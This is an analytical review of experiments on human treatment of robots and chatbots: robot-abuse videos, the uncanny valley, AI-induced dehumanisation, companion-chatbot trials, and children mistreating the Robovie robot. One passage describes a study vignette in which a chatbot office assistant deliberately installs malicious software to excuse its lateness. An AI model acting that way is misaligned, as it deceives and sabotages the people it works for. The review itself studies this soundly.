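The uncanny valley is the main reason to doubt that more humanlike robots always attract more pity, and so that designers could discourage cruelty simply by making robots look as human as possible. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human. Liking then drops steeply, and people find the robots eerie or even disgusting. It rises again as robots become indistinguishable from people, which leaves a valley in the graph of liking against human likeness. Mori expected movement to make both the rises and the drop steeper.

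The usual explanation for this eeriness is that a human-looking face leads people to expect human movement, and they are disturbed when the robot moves like a machine. If so, eeriness depends on how well a robot's features fit together, and a realistic face on a stiff body could be eerier than a crude face on the same body.

The evidence for the full uncanny valley curve is incomplete. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) reports that studies that gradually blended pictures of robots and humans found the valley, but critics doubt that we can learn much about real robots from such pictures. A review of experiments with realistic humanlike robots found none that tested the upper end of human likeness, so nobody knows whether liking recovers there.

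A robot's apparent mind can also unsettle people. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued in 2012 that machines become unnerving when they seem to have experience, but not when they seem to have agency. This contrast may be too sharp, since Grundke and colleagues describe later experiments in which people felt most averse to a robot with experience, but still rated a robot with agency less favourably than one that was only a tool.

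This creates a problem for designers, because people also feel more moral concern for a machine that seems able to feel. The robots people most want to protect might therefore be the ones they least want near them. Grundke and colleagues tested whether sympathy could overcome this aversion. They told some of 559 Americans that a robot could think and feel, and others that it was a simple tool. Participants then watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot. In one version, it put boxes on a shelf. In the other, a man used a hockey stick to push a box out of its reach and then knock the robot over.

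The participants rated how compassionate they felt on a five-point scale. Among those who had read that the robot could feel, the average was 3.54 after the attack and 2.31 after the peaceful video. Among those who had read that it was a tool, the averages were 3.34 and 2.39. Compassion was about a point higher after the attack in both groups, so the video of Atlas seems to have mattered much more than the description of its mind. The description had no significant effect on how much people liked the robot, so the experiment found no aversion that sympathy would have had to overcome.

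A second experiment, with 396 people, used the video to convey the robot's mind as well. This time people felt more compassion on average for the robot that seemed to have a mind, whether or not anyone harmed it. They also liked it more, whereas an uncanny valley of mind would mean liking it less. But the attack raised compassion by only about 0.3 points, and average liking for the robot was slightly lower after it. Grundke and colleagues conclude that harm makes people like a robot more by arousing empathy, but also makes them like it less in some other way, perhaps because the robot shows a humanlike imperfection. A design that increases either pity or liking for a robot may therefore not increase the other.

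### Does eeriness make people more protective?

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the uncanny valley does not weaken moral concern and may even strengthen it. They randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long, of people abusing a robot. A webcam recorded viewers' faces during the video, and software counted brief expressions of anger. Afterwards the viewers rated their emotions and the robot.

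| | Spider-like robot | Two-legged robot | Humanoid robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse in the video | Someone breaks off its legs one by one | People laugh at it, kick it and push it over | People laugh at it, hit it, shove it and taunt it |
| Humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Self-reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Self-reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

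Viewers were significantly angrier about the abuse of the two-legged robot and the humanoid than about the abuse of the spider. The two-legged robot was rated the eeriest and most spine-tingling, and it drew the most expressions of anger. Yang and colleagues infer that abuse of a robot that falls between machine and human fits none of people's usual categories, such as animal cruelty or property damage, and that this ambiguity strengthens their moral response.

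The comparison between the two-legged robot and the humanoid is crucial to this claim because it is supposed to show that the eerier robot gets more protection. The two did not differ significantly in humanness or eeriness, although the paper's text says they differed in eeriness. Only their spine-tingling ratings differed significantly. Viewers reported almost the same anger for both robots, so the claim depends mostly on the angry expressions.

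Those expressions are weak evidence for it. An average of 0.42 expressions of anger per viewer means that at least 58% of the people who watched the two-legged robot showed no anger that the software could detect. A few expressive people could have produced the peak. The software might also have misclassified frowns of concentration or disgust as anger.

Probably none of these robots belongs in Mori's valley. The humanoid was a Unitree G1, which has a smooth visor instead of a human face, and nobody would mistake it for a person. With only three robots, a peak in the middle could be due to anything unusual about the middle one. Viewers also rated eeriness after watching the abuse. Someone who describes the two-legged robot as spine-tingling may be reacting to the sight of people laughing as they kick it, in which case the abuse would explain both the eeriness and the anger.

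Because the robots were abused in different ways, it is also hard to attribute the spider's low scores to its body. Breaking off a robot's legs does more lasting damage than pushing it over, yet it made people less angry. Some viewers assumed they were watching a test of whether the spider could still walk. Nobody in that video seems to have jeered at the robot, whereas the other two videos looked like bullying. To find out how much the body matters, researchers would have to show people the same attacker doing the same thing to robots that differ only in appearance.

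Viewers justified their reactions in written comments. Several who saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid condemned the attackers' character, and one thought that a person who wanted to treat a robot badly would probably want to do the same to people. This is Darling's idea of cruelty as a warning sign. Others expected the treatment of robots to spread to animals and people, which is closer to Kant's argument. Yang and colleagues report that these concerns about character became more common as the robots became more humanlike, but one person who had watched the spider also warned that "we should not train people to depersonalize". These opinions show that some people find the Kantian argument convincing, but they are not evidence that the treatment of robots does carry over.

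Comparing the comments about the two-legged robot and the humanoid requires particular caution because the researchers mistakenly describe the humanoid as "animal-like" and four-legged. They then conclude that people reasoned about the two-legged robot in terms of human bullying and about the humanoid in terms of animal cruelty. At least part of that contrast may come from the mistake.

### Moral outlook

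In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined whether people with different moral outlooks respond differently to the same kick. They used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The 201 participants appear to be the same people as in the earlier paper, since the average age and the statistics for the robots' humanness match exactly. The paper therefore adds a new analysis but does not replicate the earlier results.

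Yang and colleagues calculated a "progressivism" score for each person by subtracting the average importance they gave to loyalty, authority and purity from the average they gave to care and fairness:

$$\text{progressivism} = \text{mean}(\text{care, fairness}) - \text{mean}(\text{loyalty, authority, purity})$$

They then divided participants into a high and a low group at the median. The groups differed significantly on only one outcome, willingness to be physically near the robot (5.97 for the high group and 5.46 for the low group). The type of robot affected more outcomes. Viewers of the two more humanlike robots were angrier than viewers of the spider, and more willing to accept the robot as a friend. Viewers of the humanoid were also more willing to confide in it.

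The paper's title summarises its conclusion that a robot's human likeness determines whether people care about its treatment, while people's moral foundations determine how they reason about it. The unequal videos are a problem for the first claim. The second depends on how the researchers interpreted the written answers. They report that people in the low group dismissed the spider as just a machine, while people in the high group explained at more length why morality did not apply to it. With the more humanlike robots, the low group wrote about the attackers' decency, and the high group also discussed what robots might deserve if they became sentient.

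The interaction between moral outlook and robot type was not significant, so there is little statistical evidence that the two groups responded to the robots differently. Their written answers also overlapped a good deal. One person in the low group asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?", and several in the high group raised the same worry. If anything, the study suggests that people with different moral outlooks share a concern about what cruelty to robots does to people. About 40% of those in the low group who saw a more humanlike robot even supported some form of legal protection.

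### Judging the attacker and stepping in

People can condemn an attack without feeling much for its victim. In Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), *The morality of abusing a robot*, participants watched 16 video clips of violence and abuse. The victim was either a human or a robot, and the abuse was the same for both. Participants rated how morally acceptable each action was, how violent and abusive it was, and whether the attacker intended harm. Their ratings of moral acceptability did not differ significantly between human and robot victims.

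This is surprising because robots consistently drew less sympathy than living victims in the brain scans and the comparisons with a cat. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that people judged the two kinds of abuse equally, but it fits Sparrow's view that cruelty reveals the same vice whoever the target is. When the victims fought back, however, viewers judged a robot's retaliation more harshly than a human's. They apparently thought that the attacker was behaving badly, but didn't think that the robot had the same right as a person to defend itself. One of Yang's viewers disagreed and wrote that the robot should be able to defend itself.

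In a 2020 experiment at Yale University, 30 people took part in sessions with a group of small Cozmo robots and another person, who was secretly working for the researchers and mistreated one of the robots. In some sessions the other robots responded by looking sad, and in the rest they ignored the abuse. Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad, but participants in both kinds of session reported similar empathy for the mistreated robot and similar views of how badly the person had treated it.

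The sad robots therefore seem to have changed what people did but not how sorry they felt. The robots may have acted like concerned bystanders, whose reactions show a hesitant person that something is wrong and that an objection would be welcome. A robot could have this effect even if the victim showed no sign of pain. But the sample was small, and participants might have guessed that the researchers wanted to see whether anyone would object.

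Intervening also differs from everything else people did in these experiments because it is directed at a human being. A participant who tells a stranger to leave a robot alone risks an awkward confrontation, just as they would if the stranger were bullying a colleague. If Aristotle is right about habit, someone who did this often might find it easier to speak up for a person. The Yale experiment lasted only one session, so it could not test this. It would be worth testing, since research on robot abuse has paid far more attention to whether people learn cruelty by interacting with robots than to whether they learn to stop it.

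## Experiments on whether contact with machines changes how adults treat people

In a smaller group of experiments, researchers measured how adults saw or treated other people after contact with a machine. Most participants watched the machine, read about it or chatted with it however they liked. Hardly any had to treat it kindly or cruelly, so these experiments can show carry-over effects but give little evidence about moral habituation.

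### A schema for minds

According to the schema theory described earlier, dealing with a machine that seems to have a humanlike mind is practice in dealing with people. Guingrich and Graziano think that people base this schema on their own experience and assume that other people's experience is similar. Dehumanisation means attributing less mind or less humanity to people. According to the theory, people do this when they fail to apply the whole schema, for example when they recognise that a stranger can reason but not that the stranger can suffer.

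Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people may use the schema without knowing it. Someone may call a chatbot a mere machine, perhaps because that seems the normal thing to say, and still respond to it as they would to a person. This fits what Banks found with the agent Ray, but it also makes the theory harder to test. A defender can say that users applied the schema unknowingly if habits carry over from a machine they call mindless, and that they put the machine in a separate category if habits don't. Researchers would need a way to detect the schema that doesn't depend on whether habits carry over.

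One humanlike feature may not be enough to activate it. In experiments by Ciardo and colleagues, robots made either humanlike or mechanical mistakes. The humanlike mistakes affected how people coordinated with the robot, and how far they included it socially afterwards, only if the robot also looked humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano think that people can settle on a single schema when a machine's looks and behaviour match, and switch between schemas when the looks and behaviour clash.

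In their main example of harmful practice, a user insults a chatbot whenever they are angry. The chatbot always answers politely, so the user learns that lashing out at something that replies has no consequences, and over time starts lashing out at people too. The example depends on the chatbot's reaction as well as the schema, since a chatbot that objected or ended the conversation might teach the opposite lesson.

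Guingrich and Graziano concede that the evidence for carry-over effects is limited and sometimes indirect. In the most relevant experiment they cite, Velez and colleagues had 184 people play a video game with a partner and then a money-exchange game with a stranger. Some believed their video game partner was a person, and others believed it was a computer. People were more generous to the stranger after being helped by a partner they thought was human. When they thought the helpful partner was a computer, they expected less in return from the stranger and gave fewer credits.

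This fits the idea that behaviour carries over only from partners that seem to have a human mind. But it can be explained without a shared schema, because meeting a helpful person, unlike meeting a helpful program, gives someone good reason to expect the next person to be helpful. The participants also received kindness rather than showing it, so the experiment did not test whether being kind to a machine makes people kinder.

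The other evidence is even weaker. Replika users' messages to their chatbot grew more like its own over time, but this doesn't show that they wrote differently to people. In another study, a chatbot persuaded people to give less to charity, but a leaflet might have had the same effect. Guingrich and Graziano rely heavily on observations of children whose shouting at voice assistants seemed to spread to their families.

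### How an emotional machine could make people seem less human

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) tested a different mechanism in five preregistered studies with about 1,900 people. They argue that a machine that seems to have emotions becomes relevant to people's idea of what a human being is, and lowers that idea.

Their argument uses two effects from research on social judgement, assimilation and contrast. Assimilation occurs when people treat an example as typical of its category. For instance, someone who has just thought about a politician involved in a scandal tends to trust politicians in general less. Contrast occurs when the example is too extreme to seem typical, so people use it as a standard of comparison and their judgement moves away from it. People rate themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, but less athletic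 after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

A simple formula, which Kim and McGill do not use themselves, shows how this could work with machines. Let $H$ be how human a person normally considers a stranger, on a scale from 0 to 100, $M$ how human they consider a machine, and $w$ how much the machine influences their idea of people. Their new rating of the stranger is then

$$H' = H + w(M - H)$$

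Suppose the stranger's rating is normally 85 and the machine's is 35. A weight of 0.1 lowers the stranger's rating to 80, which is assimilation, while a weight of −0.1 raises it to 90, which is contrast.

Suppose designers give the machine emotional abilities, which raise its own rating to 45. If the weight stays at 0.1, the stranger's rating is 81, slightly higher than with the cruder machine. Adding emotional abilities can therefore lower people's view of each other only if it also increases the machine's weight. With a weight of 0.2, the stranger's rating falls to 77. On this reading, the most harmful machines would be those that seem human enough to be relevant but still fall well short of people. A machine that seemed as human as the stranger would not lower the stranger's rating at all.

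The main results were as follows, with the more emotional machine first in each comparison:

| Participants | Machines compared | Outcome | More emotional | Less emotional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 (195) | Dancing robot; robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| Study 2 (451) | The same robots, with ordinary abilities | Dehumanisation of people (1–7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
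| | The same robots, with superhuman vision | Dehumanisation of people (1–7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Study 3 (651) | Therapy program; survey-analysis program | Dehumanisation of people (1–7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| Study 4 (280) | AI described as emotionally gifted; AI described as emotionally limited | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
| Study 5 (331) | Assistant that adapts to emotions; assistant that summarises information | Gave a bonus to support human operators | 37% | 50% |

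### Dancing, parkour and X-ray vision

In the first study, the dancing-robot experiment mentioned at the start, all participants watched a short video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, and read that it could make its own decisions in search and rescue operations. They then rated three proposals: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse staff wear wristbands that track and time every movement.

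People who had seen the dance were more favourable to the proposals on average, by 0.38 of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had seen it would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the video made no difference. The differences were statistically significant for the shakes and the capsule rooms but not for the wristbands. Both groups' averages were below the midpoint of the scale, so the dance made people less opposed to harsh treatment, but on average they still opposed it.

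Participants gave even the dancing robot a low average rating for experience, or the ability to feel: 1.76 out of 7, compared with 1.45 for the robot doing parkour. The dance also raised the robot's rating for agency, from 3.73 to 4.30, so we can't tell from this study which dimension mattered. Kim and McGill found that people who attributed more mind to the robot supported harsher treatment, and they treat perceived mind as the link between the dance and that support. But participants rated the robot's mind after rating the proposals, and the correlation could also arise because some people give higher ratings to everything.

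In the second study, some participants read an extra paragraph saying that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. Among people who read that its abilities were ordinary, those who saw it dance attributed less humanity to people in general than those who saw it do parkour. The effect reversed among those who read about its extra senses.

This is some of the best evidence for Kim and McGill's account. A robot with X-ray vision should make people feel more threatened or inferior, so if either feeling caused the effect, the extra senses should have strengthened it. The result also shows that perceived mind can't explain everything. The extra senses reversed the effect of the dance, even though in a pretest with 308 people they did not significantly change how much mind people saw in the robot. Guingrich and Graziano's theory might predict no carry-over from a machine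 in a category of its own, but not a reversal.

### Feeling versus thinking

The third study compared three fictitious programs. EmpathicMind offered therapy and responded to subtle emotions, InsightMind diagnosed illness from scans and records, and Mind Pre-check summarised answers to a questionnaire. People rated both EmpathicMind and InsightMind higher on agency than Mind Pre-check, but rated only EmpathicMind significantly higher on experience (2.13, compared with 1.55 for InsightMind and 1.44 for Mind Pre-check).

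Only EmpathicMind affected how participants saw other people. Participants who expected to use InsightMind rated people's humanity about the same as those who had read about the questionnaire program (dehumanisation scores of 2.92 and 2.86). So a machine can seem clever without making people seem less human, at least when it appears to have no feelings. EmpathicMind's effect was clearest on questions about whether people are superficial or "mechanical and cold, like a robot", and was not significant on questions about whether they are unsophisticated or lack self-restraint.

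Kim and McGill take this as assimilation along one dimension, in which people seem less able to feel because the machine has little capacity to feel. The effect could also be contrast. Someone who has just read about a program that notices every subtle emotion may find ordinary people cold by comparison, so the machine would do harm by seeming warmer than people. The X-ray experiment makes it unlikely that people felt outclassed by the robot's senses, but it did not test whether they felt outclassed in warmth. The dancing robot fits this explanation less well, because dancing isn't especially warm.

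Reminding people that a therapy program is different from a person should weaken the effect if it comes from assimilation, but might not help much if people are comparing their friends unfavourably with the program.

### Gift cards and donations

The fourth and fifth studies measured choices with small real consequences. In the fourth, participants read an article about AI and then rated both AI and a random stranger from 0 (a mindless object) to 100 (a mature human being). When the article described AI as emotionally gifted, AI's average rating was 41 instead of 27, and the stranger's was 78 instead of 83. Participants then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose either an Amazon or a Costco gift card to receive if they won a $25 draw.

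More people chose Amazon after reading the article that praised AI's emotional abilities. Kim and McGill infer that these readers were less bothered by the treatment of Amazon's workers, but enthusiasm for AI could also have made a technology company more attractive. The sceptical article praised "intrinsic human empathy and intuition", which may have raised the stranger's rating, so the other article may not have lowered it.

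The fifth study had a similar problem. Participants read about a company's virtual assistant and could then give a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for the company's human customer service staff. One version of the assistant adapted its tone to customers' emotional needs. The other wrote summaries so that customers wouldn't have to repeat themselves to a human operator. The second description reminded people that the operators existed and did useful work, which may have encouraged them to donate. The first suggested that the assistant could do the most human part of the operators' job, so people might have given less because the operators seemed less necessary rather than less human.

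The five studies compare emotional machines with less emotional ones. None included a group that encountered no machine, so they can't show whether people would be better off with neither. The appendix to *AI-induced dehumanization* contains a hint about this. In an earlier version of the gift card study, with 127 people, 93% chose Amazon after reading that AI could offer emotional support, compared with 74% after reading that it could never really feel. In a pretest with 40 people, 80% chose Amazon after reading about its practices. That is between the two figures, so the articles may have shifted choices in opposite directions.

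### Appearance and wording

The appendix also reports an experiment on features that designers often add to products. Its 844 participants read about a furniture website called Mango, with or without an AI designer, and said how many points they would give to a housing charity if they won a 5,000-point bonus. In the humanlike version, a mascot with eyes and limbs introduced the site in the first person. The other version had no mascot and described the site in the third person.

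With the AI designer, people offered an average of 1,318 points if they saw the humanlike version and 1,716 if they saw the other version. Without the AI designer, the humanlike version made no significant difference. Kim and McGill suggest that eyes and limbs matter only when the product also seems to have some functional intelligence. However, the humanlike AI also chatted with customers in ordinary language, while the other AI offered them menus. The websites without AI did not differ in this way, so conversation rather than the mascot might explain the whole effect.

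Another experiment in the appendix used a product that doesn't look human. Kim and McGill described the same smart exercise mirror to 202 people, emphasising either its encouraging personal messages or its precise measurements of posture. People who read about the encouragement supported harsher treatment of workers (2.89 compared with 2.46), a difference about as large as the one between dancing and parkour. A few friendly messages may therefore have as much effect as a moving humanoid body, though nobody compared the two directly.

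### How strong these results are

The effects on attitudes were small to moderate, about 0.2 to 0.4 of a standard deviation, and were consistent across robots, chatbots and a mirror. Preregistration makes it less likely that the researchers chose their analyses to suit the results. Still, the consistency is a little surprising, because many of the results passed the usual threshold for significance by only a moderate margin. If the true effects were as large as the measured ones, about two of the eight studies should have missed that threshold by chance, and none did. The team may have been lucky, or the true effects may be smaller than measured.

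The same team ran all eight studies, including three in the appendix that repeat the idea with different materials. Those three are weaker evidence than replications by researchers with no stake in the theory. Most participants were online survey takers who only watched a video or read a few paragraphs about the machine. People who use a chatbot every day already have a settled view of it, so one more description might not change how they see other people.

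The measures also differ from ordinary conduct. Participants gave up nothing by supporting capsule rooms for imaginary workers, and keeping 25 cents is weak evidence of how someone would treat a phone operator. No participant dealt with another person face to face. Kim and McGill measured every outcome within the same session and say that the change may be temporary.

### Exposure and practice

Kim and McGill's participants were only exposed to machines and never practised treating them well or badly, but the results give a reason to doubt that kindness to machines will make people kinder. Suppose someone comforts an emotionally expressive robot every evening. Guingrich and Graziano's account implies that this is practice in comforting people, while Kim and McGill's implies that the robot's emotions make people seem slightly less human to its owner, however gently the owner treats it. Both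 could be right, and the effects could cancel out. The design described earlier, which compares kind, neutral and harsh owners of the same robot, would separate the effect of treatment from the effect of exposure, because all three groups would see the same emotions.

Of the experiments described so far, only the one by Bernays and colleagues assigned people to treat a machine well or badly and then measured how they treated a person. It is the closest adult experiment to a test of whether practice on a machine carries over to people. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether a voice, a face or signs of emotion would have mattered. None of these experiments varied both a machine's features and how people treated it.

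### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

A single session can't show what happens when contact becomes routine. Guingrich and Graziano's trial lasted 21 days and found no overall effect on social health. The comparison group played Wordle and other *New York Times* word games. Skipped sessions are unlikely to explain the result, because all participants uploaded screenshots to prove that they had done their daily ten minutes, and they completed an average of 6.6 sessions a week.

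After one and two weeks, people who chatted with Replika did express more desire for company, support or someone to talk to than people who played word games (about 1.9 out of 5, compared with 1.5). By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer significant. Wanting company might lead people to seek out their friends, or it might mean the chatbot had left them wanting something it could not provide. The trial did not measure how participants treated other people.

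The more people anthropomorphised Replika, the more they said it had helped their relationships. By the last day this correlation was 0.71, compared with a non-significant 0.16 for the word games. Kim and McGill's theory might suggest the opposite, since people who see more mind in a machine should see less humanity in their friends and family. But Guingrich and Graziano also gave participants an 18-item questionnaire about their friendships, sense of belonging and other aspects of their social lives, and scores on it were unrelated to how much people anthropomorphised the chatbot. Those who saw a mind in Replika may just have been fond of it and rated it highly on everything.

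Guingrich and Graziano interpret anthropomorphism as the mechanism linking a desire for company to the chatbot's social effects. Their statistical model is consistent with this, but they did not randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed. A sociable person might both see more mind in Replika and be more inclined to think that any conversation does them good. They could have tested the mechanism by giving half the users a version that talked about its feelings and the other half a version that did not.

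In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 40 of 65 word-game players had kept playing after it ended, compared with 14 of 65 chatbot users. Similarly, when Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, participants became less attracted to it and told it less about themselves. Moral habituation needs repetition, and many people assigned to a companion chatbot seem to lose interest before they have used it much. Those who continue are people who chose the chatbot or grew attached to it, and they may have differed from others in how they treated people before they started using it.

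Other long studies have had mixed results. Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to use a chatbot socially and emotionally for five weeks, and found that their preference for spending time with other people grew. Fang and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. That study had no group without a chatbot, so both changes might have happened anyway.

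### Touch

Shiomi, Nakata and colleagues (2017), in *A Hug from a Robot Encourages Prosocial Behavior*, report that a hug from a robot makes people more inclined to act in ways that benefit others. They cite research in which hugs and back rubs released oxytocin, a hormone that promotes bonding and trust. If oxytocin explains the effect, the robot might not need to seem to have a mind, and a warm cushion that squeezed people might work just as well.

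Other experiments have not found that a robot's touch makes people more helpful. In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, a robot touched some participants and not others, and the two groups were about equally likely to help the experimenter afterward. The paper mentions earlier studies in which a robot's touch also made no difference to donations to the Red Cross or to robotics research. The results may differ partly because a brief touch involves less contact than a hug.

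The researchers suggest another reason for their result. In similar experiments on touch between people, the person who touches the participant is usually the one who then asks for help. Here the robot touched the participants, but the experimenter needed the help. Touch might have made participants more willing to help the robot, but the researchers did not test this. If so, touch would have directly affected how participants treated the robot without changing how they treated the experimenter. Measuring help for both would show whether goodwill toward a machine extends to the people around it.

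### Acting more like a robot

Researchers at three universities have proposed that robots with humanlike behaviour can reshape customers' view of themselves, an idea they call "robotoid humanness". Nield (2026) explains in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn* that the work is entirely theoretical, and the researchers did not test the idea on anyone. In 2026 several news outlets reported that using AI might make people behave like machines, and the University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* says the research "has found" the effect on customers' view of themselves.

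People unconsciously copy the expressions and speech of whoever they are talking to. Customer service robots copy people too, so each side may adjust to the other. Over many conversations, customers might drop their quirks and settle on whatever phrasing the machine handles best. Replika users' writing grew more like their chatbot's, which makes it plausible that people adjust to machines, but doesn't show that the change lasts when they talk to each other.

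Even if copying machines made people more predictable, it would not necessarily make them less kind. A customer who copies a courteous chatbot might become more polite, while one who learns to give a machine short commands might become curt with staff. Any harm would therefore depend on how politely the machine speaks and what kind of speech it rewards. Kim and McGill suggest that employees who work alongside very humanlike machines might become more willing to accept dehumanising conditions, or might value their own humanity more because the machines seem so similar. They did not test either possibility.

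### Spillover from one machine to others

Psychologists also use the word "spillover" when one machine affects how people view other machines. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed the rules. People who read about the malicious chatbot thought that chatbots in general were more likely to act immorally and deserved less moral concern. A malicious human assistant had a similar effect on people's view of human assistants.

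In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. One bad AI still lowered moral concern for all AIs, from 4.28 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. One bad human did not significantly change concern for humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as very similar to one another but know from experience how varied humans are.

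This is not a carry-over effect in the sense used here, because people changed their minds about machines. But if reading about one wicked person barely changes how people see humanity, it is surprising that watching a robot dance for a minute would change it, as Kim and McGill's work suggests. Kim and McGill might answer that a wicked person is still plainly a person, and that only something on the edge of the category can change people's idea of what belongs in it. The questions also differed, since Manoli and colleagues asked how moral human beings are and how much concern they deserve, while Kim and McGill asked how deep, warm and self-controlled they are.

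## Studies of children with robots and voice assistants

If practice on machines shapes anyone's character, the effect should be easiest to find in children, who are still learning how to treat others. Children are also more likely to believe that a robot can feel. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, compared how 415 children and 156 adults thought of a human boy, a humanoid robot and other targets. On the whole, the children thought that robots had mental lives and moral standing. With age, they tended to deny that robots could feel and to give them less moral standing.

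Sweeney's objection, that people who smash robots only get used to smashing things that cannot feel, is therefore weaker for a seven-year-old who thinks the robot is in pain. But this difference in belief also makes it risky to apply findings about children to adults. It is also unclear whether a habit would outlast the belief behind it. A child who comforts a robot at six because it seems sad may decide at twelve that it was never sad, and may then lose the habit of comforting.

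### Robovie in the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. For about 15 minutes, Robovie talked to each child about coral, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. A second experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway, and each child then answered questions for 50 minutes.

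A hidden operator controlled Robovie, which could not have managed the conversation by itself. When the interviewer mentioned another child who suspected this, 81% of the children disagreed with that child. Their answers about Robovie varied with age:

| Answer | Age 9 (%) | Age 12 (%) | Age 15 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| Robovie can be sad | 70 | 73 | 46 |
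| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 |
| It was wrong to stop Robovie's turn | 70 | 93 | 57 |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 |
| It would be wrong for aliens to crush Robovie and recycle it | 87 | 93 | 57 |

The 15-year-olds gave Robovie significantly less moral standing overall than either younger group did, and the two younger groups did not differ significantly. Kahn and colleagues tested no adults, so scepticism might peak in the teenage years, though Reinecke and colleagues' results suggest that it lasts.

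More children agreed that the interruption was unfair (88%) than thought that Robovie had feelings (60%). Taking turns in a game may be enough to make children apply the rules of fairness to a machine, even if they doubt that it feels anything. However, Robovie had just complained of unfairness, and the interviewer asked the children whether they agreed with the complaint. A comparison with a Robovie that went into the closet quietly would have shown how much its protests affected the children's answers.

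All the children thought it was fine to put a broom in a closet, 98% thought it was wrong to put a person in one, and 54% thought it was wrong to put the robot, Robovie, in one. Yet only 11% thought that people should not be able to sell Robovie. Kahn and colleagues suggest that such robots may belong to a new category, neither alive nor lifeless. But pets are also things that people may buy and sell and should not frighten. If children think of robots as being like pets, they might carry any cruelty they learn with robots over to animals before people.

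Kahn and colleagues cite a study by Rachel Severson as evidence that the children were not just playing along. Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that various things could feel. Children who attributed feelings to a stuffed dog said that they were pretending, but those who attributed social and moral qualities to the robot dinosaur Pleo did not.

Few children defended Robovie, even when they thought it deserved better. Fewer than one in twenty said anything as the experimenter led it away. Their silence may show deference more than indifference, since they were in a laboratory with two adults in charge, but it is a reason not to assume that interview answers predict how children will act.

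Kahn and colleagues were thinking of a carry-over effect when they had Robovie object. They worry that a robot that fetches water and plays cards on command would teach a child to be a master, without the give and take through which children learn from each other. Their concern is whether the machine ever refuses, a feature that the experiments with adults hardly examined. The study didn't measure how the children treated anyone afterwards.

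### Abuse in a shopping mall

Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, observed how children treated a robot when no adult was telling them what to do. They sent a Robovie through a shopping complex in Osaka, where it politely asked anyone in its path to step aside. According to Kate Darling's IEEE Spectrum article *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, some children deliberately blocked its way, and some went on to kick, punch and shake it. One called it an idiot eight times. The abuse happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby, so the researchers programmed the robot to flee toward people taller than 1.4 metres.

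In a second paper, *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of the abusers. All were under ten and 20 were boys, according to Big Think's *Children Will Lead the Crusade Against Our Robotic Masters*. 74% described the robot as humanlike and 13% as machine-like. Half believed they were causing it stress or pain. The reasons they gave most often were curiosity, enjoyment and pressure from other children.

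So perceiving feeling in a robot does not always restrain cruelty, and it may sometimes be part of the attraction. A child who wants to see how a robot reacts will get more out of one that protests than out of an object that does nothing. The Kantian argument also fits these children better than the adults who hammered robots in laboratories, because no experimenter had ordered the children to abuse the robot, several enjoyed it, and half thought that they were hurting something. If cruelty to machines does affect character, the effect should appear in these children, but Nomura and colleagues did not follow them up.

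The researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so the interviews don't rule out that believing a robot can suffer discourages abuse. Half the abusers held this belief, but if 80% of the children who left the robot alone held it too, it would be more common among children who showed restraint. The children were also answering an adult who had just seen them misbehave, and some may have said that the robot was in pain because it seemed the right thing to admit.

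*Influence of Animallike Affective Non-verbal Behavior on Children's Perceptions* avoids the first problem because its study did not select children for being abusive. Some of the children met an animal-shaped robot that behaved as if it had an animal's emotions, and they attributed more mental abilities to it than other children did. Children who rated the robot's social qualities more highly were less accepting of cruelty toward it, but children who attributed more mental abilities to it were not generally less accepting. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that children may spare a robot because they see it as company rather than because they think it has a mind. That is closer to Cappuccio's argument about relationships than to Kant's about suffering.

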